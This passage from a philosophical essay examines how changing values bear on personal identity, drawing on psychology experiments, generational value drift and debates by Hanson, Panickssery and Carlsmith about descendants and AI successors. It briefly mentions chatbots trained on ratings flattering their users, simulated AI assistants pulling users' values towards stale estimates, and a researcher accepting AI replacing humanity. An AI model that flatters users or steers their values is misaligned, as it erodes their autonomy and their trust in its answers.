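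Current systems may already follow some of these rules without anyone having chosen them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks resembles the first rule, because people click on what they want at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Pettigrew's weighted average isn't in the table, but it would face the same problem. If later values count, anyone who can shape them can get the choice they want by instilling values that favor it. Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer, comes close to this, except that she would be changing her own values. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so with her current values she would find police work frustrating. But she expects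 the job to make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her today. If the average gives enough weight to her later values, she should join the police because the job will turn her into someone who likes it.

That is odd but perhaps harmless when Aneri does it knowingly. It is worse when someone else arranges it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values, so her approval may not show that the nudge was legitimate. Pettigrew has since used his weighted average to look for a better test. Any such test would probably have to give less weight to selves whom somebody created to get their approval, so how a value arose would matter again. Although owning a value doesn't settle whether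 it has authority, the value's history can weaken its authority.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population whose members use AI assistants that learn their values. People's values change as they explore at random, drift towards their friends' values, learn from their surroundings, and are pulled by their assistants towards the assistants' estimates of what they value. Each estimate is a running average of the user's values, so it always lags behind them, and the assistant in effect acts on behalf of the user's earlier self.

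The size of the lag depends on the strength of the assistant's pull (*α*) and the speed at which it updates its estimate (*λ*). If we leave out friends and random exploration and assume the surroundings change at a steady rate, the equations imply that the user lags 1 + *α*/*λ* times as far behind her surroundings as she would without an assistant. With a pull of 0.2 and an updating speed of 0.05, she lags five times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and conclude that assistants should adapt as people and their circumstances change. They also describe a trust trap, in which a user and her assistant agree so closely that she keeps relying on it while both lose touch with their surroundings.

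This conclusion depends on their measure of success. Their simulated people do well when their values, and their assistants' estimates, fit the surroundings, so keeping old values counts as a loss whenever the surroundings have changed. They say that they aren't making an ethical claim, and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If Agnes had had such an assistant from the age of twenty, it would have pulled her back a little every year towards the flat and the collection tins, while her friends burnt out and her house went up in value. At seventy she might complain that it had held her back, though at twenty she would probably have wanted a stronger pull.

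## How people judge identity when values change

Philosophers' claims about changed values often rest on their intuitions about particular cases. To many readers, the middle-aged Russian no longer seems to be the man his wife married, and the Ned with a splinter in his brain seems to have lost something that the Ned who read Tolstoy kept. Over roughly the last twenty years, psychologists and philosophers have presented stories like these to hundreds of ordinary people to find out which changes make someone seem like a different person.

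### Losing a memory and losing a conscience

In 1848 an accident drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived, but became so impulsive and bad-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute parts of the story, but it is still the standard example of an injury that made someone a different person.

We can't tell from Gage's case which kinds of change matter most, because so much about him changed at once. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) therefore tested one loss at a time. They told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash in 2049. In one version, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the others, he loses only his ability to recognize objects, his desires, his memories, or his conscience. Without his conscience, he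 can't tell right from wrong and isn't moved by other people's suffering. Each participant read one version and rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

The average answer was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when Jim couldn't recognize objects. It rose to 3.7 when he lost his memories or his desires, and to 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Only the last average is past the midpoint of the scale. Someone who held the memory criterion would have expected the loss of his memories to produce the highest average.

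But Jim loses all moral feeling, whereas Agnes replaces one set of moral views with another. Strohminger and Nichols ran another experiment that is closer to her case. They asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25, and to rate how much each of 56 changes would alter his true self, from 0 to 100 per cent. Changes in moral traits averaged 62, personality 45, memory 36, and preferences such as a taste for classical music 31. Becoming selfish scored 63 and becoming generous 61. All fourteen moral traits scored higher than anything else on the list, and older and younger participants gave similar answers.

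If we count connections as Parfit does, Agnes could lose all her values overnight and still be strongly connected to the woman who held them. Ordinary people evidently give some connections much more weight than others. In a third experiment, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed one trait. They rated losing memories of commuting to work as a 22 per cent change, losing the ability to recognize celebrities as 19 per cent, and losing the ability to recognize loved ones as 69 per cent, which was higher than most of the moral traits. Strohminger and Nichols think people care most about whatever affects a person's relationships with others, and that morality comes first because we use it to judge whom we can trust.

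Other researchers have found factors that may matter as much as morality. Participants in the pill experiment rated all the traits on one page, which may have encouraged them to rank the traits against one another. *The Aesthetic Self* reports that when each participant considered only one change, a change in taste in music or art affected perceived identity much as a moral change did. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue that purpose matters more directly than morality. One of their characters, Stanley, is a bad man with a gift for hacking, and they varied whether he lost his purpose, his bad character or both in an accident. Agnes's case doesn't help us choose between morality and purpose, because helping strangers was both her main moral conviction and what she lived for.

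### Families who have watched it happen

Those answers concerned imaginary people, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015) later surveyed 248 relatives and friends of real patients, recruited through online support groups. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages honesty, empathy and respect for social rules, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 served as a comparison because they had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. The respondents, three-quarters of whom were describing a spouse or partner, said whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath, whether they still felt they knew the patient, and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

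Families reported the most change in identity for frontotemporal dementia and the least for ALS, although the illnesses disrupted daily life to about the same degree. The gap was 1.54 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen frontotemporal dementia family would report more change than a randomly chosen ALS family about 86 times in 100. The gap between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's was smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations.

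Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each symptom affected whether someone seemed to be the same person, holding the other symptoms fixed. On a scale where 0 means no connection, moral change scored 0.73, trouble with language 0.15 and amnesia almost exactly 0. They conclude that amnesia has no measurable effect.

For the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory was 0.28, about half the 0.52 for moral traits, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 114 of these patients, a moderate effect of memory remains possible. The survey was also done only once, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband may have judged his character more harshly as a result. Strohminger and Nichols tested one reversed explanation, in which a souring relationship makes the patient seem changed, and found weaker links, but a single survey can't show which came first. Dementia also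 rarely makes people kinder, so the study couldn't separate the effect of moral change in general from the effect of moral decline.

### Changing for the better and for the worse

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Kevin Tobia (2015) varied the direction of Gage's change while keeping its size and cause the same. Half of the 140 participants read that a kind man who enjoyed helping people became, after the accident, a cruel man who enjoyed harming them. The other half read about a cruel man who became kind.

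Participants read about two people who disagree. Art thinks Phineas is still the same person but has changed in some ways. Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is somebody else. Participants then rated their own view from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

Tobia then asked another 140 people about Parfit's Russian. Half read the original story, and half read about a young man with anti-socialist ideals who later wants to give the land to the peasants. This is nearly the reversal that makes the wife's loyalty look less admirable. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* describes a further experiment with about 120 people, in which a research volunteer called John turns from kind to cruel, or from cruel to kind, after brain surgery. He then asks the laboratory to destroy its data about him, a request only John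 has the right to make.

| Story | Average after a change for the better | Average after a change for the worse | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phineas Gage | 2.61 | 3.26 | 0.36 |
| The Russian | 2.85 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| John's research data | 2.77 | 3.80 | 0.52 |

In every story people were more willing to call the man a different person if he had become worse. The effect size is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 means that someone who read about the decline would lean further towards Bart than someone who read about the improvement about 60 times in 100. (Tobia's printed figures for the Russian don't quite fit together, probably because of a copying slip. If they are right, that effect is nearer 0.33.)

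These differences are modest, and all six averages are on Art's side of the midpoint. Even when a kind man had come to enjoy hurting people, the typical participant leaned towards saying he was the same man.

The questions about the Russian and John have another weakness. Participants who agreed with Bart about the Russian also had to accept that his wife was still bound by her promise, and those who agreed with Art had to accept that she was free of it. So someone who wanted the peasants to get the land would have agreed with Bart in the original story and with Art in the reversed one, even without any view about identity. In the Gage story, no such outcome depends on the answer, and its effect was the smallest of the three.

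Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change could really matter to identity. One of his examples suggests that it can't. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes Charlie Gordon, who has a mental disability, extremely intelligent, but his intelligence later fades. Tobia thinks readers see the clever Charlie as the same man who had the operation, but see his decline as a kind of death. If both reactions were literally correct, the clever Charlie would be the original Charlie, but the final Charlie would not be the clever one, so by transitivity he would not be the original either. Yet the final Charlie has the original's body and is almost exactly like him. It is much easier to believe that readers are mourning a loss than that they are seeing a different man.

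### "The same person", heard two ways

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected to this whole line of research. As Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) explain the criticism in *The moral self and moral duties*, participants who say that Jim isn't the same person mean that he is no longer like his old self, not that he is a numerically different person who no longer owes Jim's debts.

Lithuanian has separate phrases for the same one (*tas pats*) and the same sort (*toks pats*). English uses "same" for both, so English speakers have to guess which meaning a researcher intends. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika tested both Lithuanian phrases, and found that people were more likely to agree that a man who had lost his memories was the same person when the question used *tas pats*.

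*One—But Not the Same* reports two experiments that measured identity judgments through names and pronouns, which people use to keep track of a person without thinking about philosophy. Someone who says of a cruel man that "he" was once kind is treating the cruel man and the kind man as one person. By this measure, neither the direction of a moral change nor the loss of a conscience had any detectable effect on whether people treated someone as the same individual.

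Everett and colleagues tried a different test, based on the idea that if you think your mother is literally gone, you should also think you no longer owe the patient in her bed what you owed her. They asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them and imagine that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. When the swap caused no psychological change, 76 per cent said that the patient with the loved one's brain was the loved one, and 18 per cent said that neither patient was. The share who said neither was 32 per cent when both patients had lost their memories and 40 per cent when both had lost their consciences. Participants then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient. Most chose the one with the loved one's brain, but more refused to save either if both had lost their consciences.

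Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people track something like personal identity, not just similarity. But dislike of the patients without consciences could explain the result at least as well. Those patients felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture the people they used to love. You might be less willing to save such a patient even if you were sure he was the same person, just as you might stop visiting a brother who had become cruel.

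The dementia survey supports the same conclusion. Wives who reported that their husbands sometimes seemed like strangers also listed the patient as their spouse on a form. They still knew he was their husband, and were describing how he had changed.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who has worked on several of these studies, suggests that both meanings may be legitimate. His *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* compares being the same person with concepts that we apply by two standards at once. We might say that a dull researcher with a laboratory and a doctorate is a scientist in one sense, but not a scientist at all when we consider what science is really for. Gage could likewise be the same person by the ordinary criteria but not by a standard that involves values. If so, the public has no settled objection to the view that Agnes is one woman throughout. Their answers are closer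 to addressing Schechtman's characterization question, about which traits make someone who she is.

### Whose true self?

When people judge what belongs to someone's "true self", which is a question of characterization, their own values affect their answers. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told 130 participants about people who changed, such as a deadbeat father and a jerk of a boyfriend. Participants said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, the deepest part of his being, or from his "surface self", which he had picked up from society or other people. They were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self. In a second study, with 201 participants, liberals tended to attribute changes towards liberal views to the true self, and conservatives tended to do the same for changes towards conservative views.

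Newman and colleagues also asked about a man who feels attracted to other men but believes that acting on the attraction is wrong. Liberals were more likely to say that the attraction reflected his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did. Frankfurt would have asked which of the two the man himself accepted.

A much larger replication supports both findings. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the two studies with 803 Americans. They measured effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for. The effect for the preference for good changes was 0.20, still large but down from 0.39 in the original. The effect of politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. The reason for this increase is unclear, because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people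 call themselves independent, and American politics had also had years to become more polarized. They also note that Wong and Feldman have successfully replicated Strohminger and Nichols's work on the moral self.

Most of this evidence comes from Americans who answer surveys online. In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online debate, defenders of the research reported that Russians, who tend to have a low opinion of human nature, and Tibetan Buddhists, who deny that the self exists, also see the true self as good. Several anthropologists and psychologists doubted that the idea extends across cultures, and Strohminger accepted in reply that its universality was not yet settled.

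People don't always see the deepest part of a person as good. When Strohminger and Nichols asked 318 people which traits would follow a man's soul into a new body, honesty came first, with an average of 5.4 out of 7, and evil came second, with 5.3. People seem to think that both virtues and vices go deep, but when someone changes, people are more inclined to see the good version as the real one.

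These results suggest that people who admire Agnes at twenty would say that comfort and property had buried the real Agnes, while people who admire her at seventy would say that she had finally grown into herself. The two groups could agree on every fact about her friends, her daughter and her houses. At least part of their disagreement about whether her later values are really hers would be a disagreement about whether those values are good.

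The experiments show that people commonly confuse disowning a value with judging it bad. They don't show that owning a value is just approving of it. Few people who admire hard work would conclude that brainwashed Beth's devotion to philosophy was her own, though it would be worth asking them. But the results give us a reason to check our reactions to such cases. A pacifist who feels that the injured Ned's splinter brought out the real Ned should ask whether she would say the same if it had made him love war.

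### Judging oneself

Agnes also judges her own changes, and stepwise approval relies on her judgement. *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) reports five studies of how people think changes would affect their own continuity. People expected improvements to disturb it less than declines would. Their expectations and wishes also mattered. Getting worse seemed especially disruptive to people who had expected to get better, and less so to those who had expected to get worse.

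Jennifer Rowe suggests in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* that people might be more willing to call Gage the same man if he had consciously embraced the change in his character. Agnes embraces all of her changes, so if she reacts as Molouki and Bartels's participants did, she should feel very little loss of self at any step. The same applies to Victor as he becomes cruel.

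So when Agnes says at seventy that she has always been herself, her feeling adds less support than it seems to, because it comes partly from her approval of the changes, which we already knew about. A person who cites both "I agreed to every step" and "I still feel like me" may be counting the same approval twice.

How connected people feel to their future selves also affects what they do. In *On intertemporal selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) gave university students who were about to graduate a short text about how much graduation changes a person's identity. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate within a week and a larger one, worth up to $240, in a year. Those who had read that graduation would change them greatly were more likely to choose the smaller, earlier certificate.

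Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about one's old age if few of one's present hopes would survive until then. After reading a paragraph, these students behaved roughly as he described. The experiment shows that people discount the future in this way, but it doesn't show that they are right to, and someone who accepts the Extreme Claim could call it a mistake. It also shows how easily people's sense of connection to their future selves can change. If a friend convinced the young Agnes that her ideals would fade, she might save less for her old age, even though just as many of her convictions would actually survive.

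People tend to expect their current values to last. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked thousands of adults aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some said how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older reported. For example, 28-year-olds expected to change less by 38 than 38-year-olds said they had changed since 28. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, especially in their values, which are hard to check afterwards. If the pattern is right, though, most people at any age believe they have already become the person they will remain.

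The effect on Agnes would be like that of the shifting baseline in the self-torturer's choices. At thirty-three she knows that her views have changed since she was twenty but supposes that they have now settled, and she thinks the same at forty-one and at fifty. Gandhi could see the point of swearing to stop at five pills because he knew what they would do, but Agnes would see no reason for such an oath because she doesn't expect her views to change again.

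## From one life to a line of generations

David Hume compared the mind to a commonwealth in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The citizens of a commonwealth govern and obey one another and raise the children who will take their places, and it can remain the same commonwealth while its members, its laws and even its constitution change. Hume thought a person could likewise change her character and opinions without losing her identity. Applied in reverse, the comparison suggests that a people, or even humanity, might change its values as gradually as Agnes did and still call the new ones its own.

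Parfit compared persons with nations and clubs. He thought a nation's existence involves nothing beyond its citizens living together in certain ways on their territory. He imagined a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about this, Parfit thought that asking whether they had revived it or founded a new one exactly like it was as empty as the question about the middle of his Combined Spectrum.

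These comparisons are about identity, so they leave open the other two questions that Agnes's life raised. England was still England after its people stopped believing that kings ruled by divine right, but it doesn't follow that the English of 1600 should have deferred to the English of 1900 about kings.

### What one generation can pass on

Memories, intentions and lasting convictions can link Agnes at seventy to Agnes at twenty. Memory, the link that mattered most to Locke, doesn't connect generations. Nobody alive remembers 1789, though nations talk about their memories too. We know about it because somebody told us, just as Parfit's climber knew about the shout. A girl can't remember her great-great-grandmother's near-starvation, but she can learn about it, and the story may make her careful with bread.

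Intentions carry over between generations somewhat better. A mason can start a cathedral that his grandson finishes, but the grandson has to decide to finish it. Korsgaard found it strained to describe one person as a series of agents who carry out each other's plans under a contract. Generations really are a series of agents, but the later ones never agreed to carry out the earlier ones' plans.

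Upbringing passes on values more directly, though some get lost. If every generation hands on nine-tenths of the values it received, 53 per cent of the original values remain after six generations, 48 per cent after seven and 12 per cent after twenty. If Parfit's fraction is applied to values alone, strong connectedness with the first generation would end after about two hundred years. Texts can avoid this loss, because a reader in the twentieth generation can go back to the original. But readers interpret texts through their own values. Many of the men who signed the American declaration that "all men are created equal" owned slaves, and later readers used the same sentence to argue against slavery.

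The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, compares influencing the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect someone you love miles downstream. You can splash, heat the water or drop in a rock, but the river soon flows as it did before. Even a dam may only delay the water until it overflows. Constitutions, languages and laws last longer because so many people coordinate around them, but for the same reason few people ever get the chance to change them much. You could also save money for a future cause, if you can control how your heirs spend it. Hanson thinks the most reliable method is probably to have children who have children, as living things have done for billions of years. He takes the method's popularity as evidence that it works. It has kept family lines going, but it has been much less reliable at passing on grandparents'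 values to their grandchildren.

### Whose approval counts

When Agnes buys her first house, the woman who approves of the purchase and the woman who has to live there are nearly the same. When a generation drains a marsh or abolishes an inheritance, many of the people who will live with the result haven't been born, and by the time they can object, those who approved it will be dead. Unlike a young woman who goes without for the sake of her old age, a generation that goes without for its grandchildren can't expect to enjoy the result itself.

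A people can also change its values without anyone changing their mind. Suppose an island has a hundred adults, all of whom believe that land should be owned in common. Every year two of the oldest die, and two young people who believe in private ownership come of age. After 26 years supporters of private ownership are the majority, and after 50 nobody holds the old view. Agnes had some reason, good or bad, for each conviction she revised, whereas nobody on the island reconsidered anything.

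Suppose the islanders vote in year 26 to divide up the land, and the motion passes by 52 to 48. Whether they can say "we approved" depends on who "we" are:

- If a majority of living adults is enough, they approved.
- If everyone has to agree, they didn't, and they won't until the last of the old believers dies.
- If everyone who has ever been an adult there gets a vote, and the dead vote as they believed, the motion fails by 100 to 52. It would pass in year 51, by 102 to 100.

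So giving the dead a vote would delay the change by twenty-five years but not prevent it. Pettigrew had to choose weights for Agnes's past and future selves, and the islanders must do the same for their ancestors and descendants. But Agnes's selves never vote at the same time, whereas the islanders of year 26 disagree face to face, and forty-eight of them are about to lose something they care about.

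In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out another weakness of majority approval. Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose the island has three clans of equal size with different ideas about what to do with a meadow by the sea.

| Clan | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | Free pasture | Pasture with a toll | Orchard | Harbour |
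| Growers | Orchard | Harbour | Free pasture | Pasture with a toll |
| Fishers | Harbour | Free pasture | Pasture with a toll | Orchard |

The meadow starts as free pasture. The growers and the fishers vote to turn it into a harbour, then the herders and the growers vote to replace the harbour with an orchard, and finally the herders and the fishers vote to replace the orchard with a toll pasture. Two-thirds of the island approved each step, but all three clans would rather have the free pasture they started with. They could vote to go back to it if somebody proposed it, but then the growers and the fishers could vote for the harbour again. Quinn's self-torturer needed circular preferences to end up somewhere he hated, but the islanders end up with the toll pasture without anyone having circular preferences or changing their preferences along the way.

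A rule for making decisions helps, and Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a state relies on one. But each generation inherits its rule from people who are mostly dead and needs a way to decide whether to keep it.

### Chimps, llamas and grandchildren

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, has suggested when gradual change in a people would be acceptable, in a short essay on why she isn't a "successionist", someone who would welcome superior AI systems replacing humanity. Her objection rests on a preference for her own kind, which she thinks biology has built into her, like her preference for her own family. She wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Successionists tend to assume that she must define value in a way that requires flesh-and-blood humans, but she agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify. If extinction were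 almost certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she objects to choosing one because it is better than we are.

Panickssery does accept improvement if it is extremely gradual. Each generation has to endorse and produce the next, and there can be no particular moment when anyone is replaced. She compares this to our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). The chimps could instead have raised llamas for meat, and the llamas could eventually have become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilized the chimps and taken over the planet. The llamas might run the world as well as we do, or better, but she objects that the chimps' line would have ended.

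Some people have told her that if she accepts our evolution, she should also accept an accurate simulation of the same process, sped up enormously. Her family would be uploaded to a computer, and their remote descendants would come out and repopulate the world. She replies that this might be fine if there were certainly no bugs and the uploads really were her family, living lives as real as ours. Every intermediate creature would also have to live its whole life, because she values her children for their own sake and not for the grandchildren they might produce. So by "gradual" she means many small steps, each with a whole life, even if they take little calendar time. At a thousand times normal speed, a generation of twenty-five years would take about nine days.

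Panickssery is less sure about editing herself, gene by gene, into one of her own remote descendants. She thinks she might accept it if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. This case involves no children, so all the changes happen to a single person, as they do for Agnes. The descendant might also share very little of her DNA. A person has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, so a descendant ten generations on would get, on average, about a thousandth of their DNA from Panickssery, and might get none. She would be exchanging most of what is distinctive in her genome for DNA from about a thousand strangers.

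Her condition doesn't seem to escape the problem of Gandhi and the pills. Suppose each generation is content for its children to care slightly less about strangers than it does, and the children always do. After enough generations, concern for strangers can disappear, as Gandhi's reluctance to kill did, and the people at the end might be perfectly cruel. Yet every generation endorsed and produced the next, and at no moment did one group replace another. A fence is also harder to build here than it was for Gandhi, who could refuse the next pill. A people can't stop having children without dying out, and the children will make up their own minds.

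Birth offers some protection that Gandhi lacked. Each pill changes values that the last one had already altered, but a baby doesn't start out with the opinions its parents reached at fifty. If babies in every century have roughly the same capacity for affection, fear and sympathy, each generation partly starts again, and a slide that depends on upbringing has to overcome this every time. Panickssery herself wouldn't tamper with the mixture of evolution and reflection we already have unless that mixture were bound to fail. Editing genes would remove birth's protection, because it changes what babies start with.

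The condition is also hard to reconcile with her own example. Our ape ancestors cared for their young, but none of them endorsed the direction their line was taking. If caring for one's children counts as endorsement, nearly every generation has endorsed the next, including those appalled by their children's beliefs. If endorsement means approving of the children's values after serious thought, our evolution doesn't meet the condition.

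One reader of the essay asked what she meant by her "kind", and suggested that anyone happy for their grandchildren to take their place was already a successionist and disagreed only about the terms. That seems too quick, because a woman can want grandchildren without wanting whichever creatures would run the planet best. But the question shows that the condition is useful for distinguishing having heirs from having somebody take your place, a distinction the llama story makes vivid. The condition doesn't settle whether the heirs' values are still ours.

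### Descendants who disagree with us

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, a 2023 blog post, Hanson argues that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour even if nobody builds advanced AI. He assumes that human beings are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. A decade might then bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. If this happens fast enough, many of us will still be alive, and weaker than our descendants.

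The first two assumptions are plausible. The third is a forecast about growth, and most of the urgency depends on it. Without it, Hanson's argument still implies that our descendants will come to differ from us, but over a much longer time.

People dispute how deeply values changed in the past. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's debates with two people who are more worried about AI than Hanson is. The researcher Katja Grace suggested that people's means change a lot while their core ends, such as enjoying happiness, stay the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and, on reflection, endorse most of our values. Hanson replied that such a person might miss many things, including worship of his gods,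 respect for elders and duty to the family line. He added that arguments rarely change people's values, which mostly depend on their circumstances.

Hanson also asked Grace how abstractly we should describe the values we hope will survive. Someone might not mind losing a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if people kept something complex and difficult that rewarded skill in the same way. He saw no principle for choosing where to stop. This is a problem for anyone who measures value overlap, including in Agnes's case. By seventy, she has lost the conviction she held at twenty if we describe it as "a stranger matters as much as a cousin", but she still has it if we describe it as "look after people", a conviction almost everybody shares.

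Even so, Hanson favours letting descendants change. He gives an evolutionary reason in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He counts as "genes" whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that natural selection favours instincts to side with our descendants, even those who differ from us greatly. He applies this to AI systems that inherit our culture, but he means it for human descendants too.

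This argument's definition of descent creates a problem for it. If descent runs through culture, people are our descendants to the extent that they inherit our culture, so the more alien their values are, the less they descend from us in that sense. Hanson could reply that each generation inherits from the one before, but that gives him only continuity without connectedness. What natural selection favours also doesn't settle what anyone should want. For example, it would presumably favour Agnes having eight children, but that doesn't settle whether she should want them.

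Panickssery and Hanson would also disagree about the llamas. If the chimps had taught the llamas their customs, and the llamas had kept them, Hanson would have to count the llamas as the chimps' descendants. Panickssery wouldn't, because the chimps had no young. Hanson could object that her human great-grandchildren may have values she would hate. She could truthfully answer that people love their children without first checking their opinions, but she would be conceding that her condition protects a family line and not its values.

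Hanson's more persuasive reason is about fairness. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that having descendants always carries the risk that they will forget what we care about, and that our ancestors took this risk with us. He also fears that a civilization determined to keep its descendants the same would have to stay in its own solar system, because it could not control colonists around other stars, and that it would slowly decay there.

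Hanson's recent writing is gloomier. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he described how old people discover that their culture's deepest values have changed, as well as its houses and gadgets. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that he can no longer be loyal to his culture. He has developed the idea of cultural drift on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where one post from September 2026 is titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. He now seems to distinguish cultural change that helps people cope with their circumstances from change that merely happens.

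That distinction doesn't settle whether the new values are a people's own. A value can spread because the groups that hold it have more children or win more wars, even if nobody ever found a reason for it. A people whose values changed that way would be rather like the Ned with the splinter, who picked up the arguments afterwards. If the values spread because neighbours saw how others lived and liked it, the people would be more like the Ned in the choir.

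### Trusting only oneself, and only now

Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's challenge seriously but thinks one of Hanson's favourite arguments fails. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad that the process that produced them didn't produce someone with different values. If we set in motion a future full of people who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. So he asks whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change people's values. (The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, allows that moral progress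 could be an illusion.) Hanson seems to want the Greeks to be horrified by us even after reflection, and also wants us to be as relaxed about our descendants as they were about theirs. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for being horrified by our own descendants.

Carlsmith is also uneasy about controlling our descendants, and he doesn't conclude that we should. His unease grows in *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024), where "atheism" means distrust of any power whose values differ from one's own. The essay starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future that lost just one important human value might be almost worthless. Without boredom, for example, people might replay one perfect experience for ever. The general worry is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary life but conflict when someone pursues either of them to an extreme. Utilitarians, the devout and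 libertarians all oppose stealing from the poor, but they would want very different things if they could rearrange the universe.

Carlsmith notes that this reasoning also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy most of what matters. To Yudkowsky, then, they are like the robot that wants only paperclips. Utilitarians might also split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness. Somebody who followed the reasoning all the way would distrust everyone else's values, and then his own future values, since a book, a love affair or even indigestion might alter them slightly. He would trust only himself to rule the universe, and only as he was at that exact moment. Carlsmith thinks some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's fears tend in this direction unless something stops them, though he says this isn't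 Yudkowsky's view and doesn't recommend it himself. By this standard, Agnes at twenty should be horrified by herself at twenty and a half, even though she has kept 99 of her 100 convictions.

How much a small difference in values matters depends on what those values are like. Suppose two trustees must divide a fund between strangers and family. One gives strangers 51 per cent of the weight and the other gives them 49. If every pound does as much good as the last, the first trustee gives the whole fund to strangers and the second gives it all to the family. But if each extra pound does less good than the one before, in the way economists often assume, the first splits the fund 51 to 49 and the second 49 to 51, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Most people's values seem closer to the second kind, at least for ordinary amounts of money. A grandmother who wants some money to go to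 strangers and some to the family could accept either trustee if they had the second kind of values, but not if they had the first kind and a great deal of money.

Hanson would probably welcome the deeper atheism because it shows where distrust leads. If your own self next week fails the standard, it is far too strict to apply to your great-grandchildren. He would also say that we can live safely among people with other values if we share laws with them. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing a future run by far more capable robots to a country chosen for retirement, where you need the locals to respect your property but not to share your tastes.

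Carlsmith could accept the first point and still deny that we should trust descendants whose values would horrify us on reflection, since rejecting an absurdly strict standard doesn't mean giving up standards altogether. He is closer to Hanson on law. He thinks much of the fear comes from imagining that a single agent will rule everything and pursue its values without limit. Nobody can safely be trusted with that much power, and human beings have mostly used checks and balances to keep anyone from holding it. One commenter on his essay added that every new baby will have values slightly different from ours and will dilute our power, yet few of us think ordinary population growth is bad for us. But Carlsmith warns that dividing power isn't enough, because people who care about good things need enough power to protect those things. A country is a good place to retire only while its laws still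 bind the locals, and he doubts that legal and social incentives would keep restraining beings who held most of the hard power.

Checks and balances also work only among people who are alive at the same time. Old people can vote, own property and go to court while the young take over. Once they die, their wishes depend on what their children learnt to care about and on whether the courts still enforce their wills.

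## Whether the same reasoning licenses a gradual handover to AI

In September 2025 a group of technologists met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he could accept humans dying out, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

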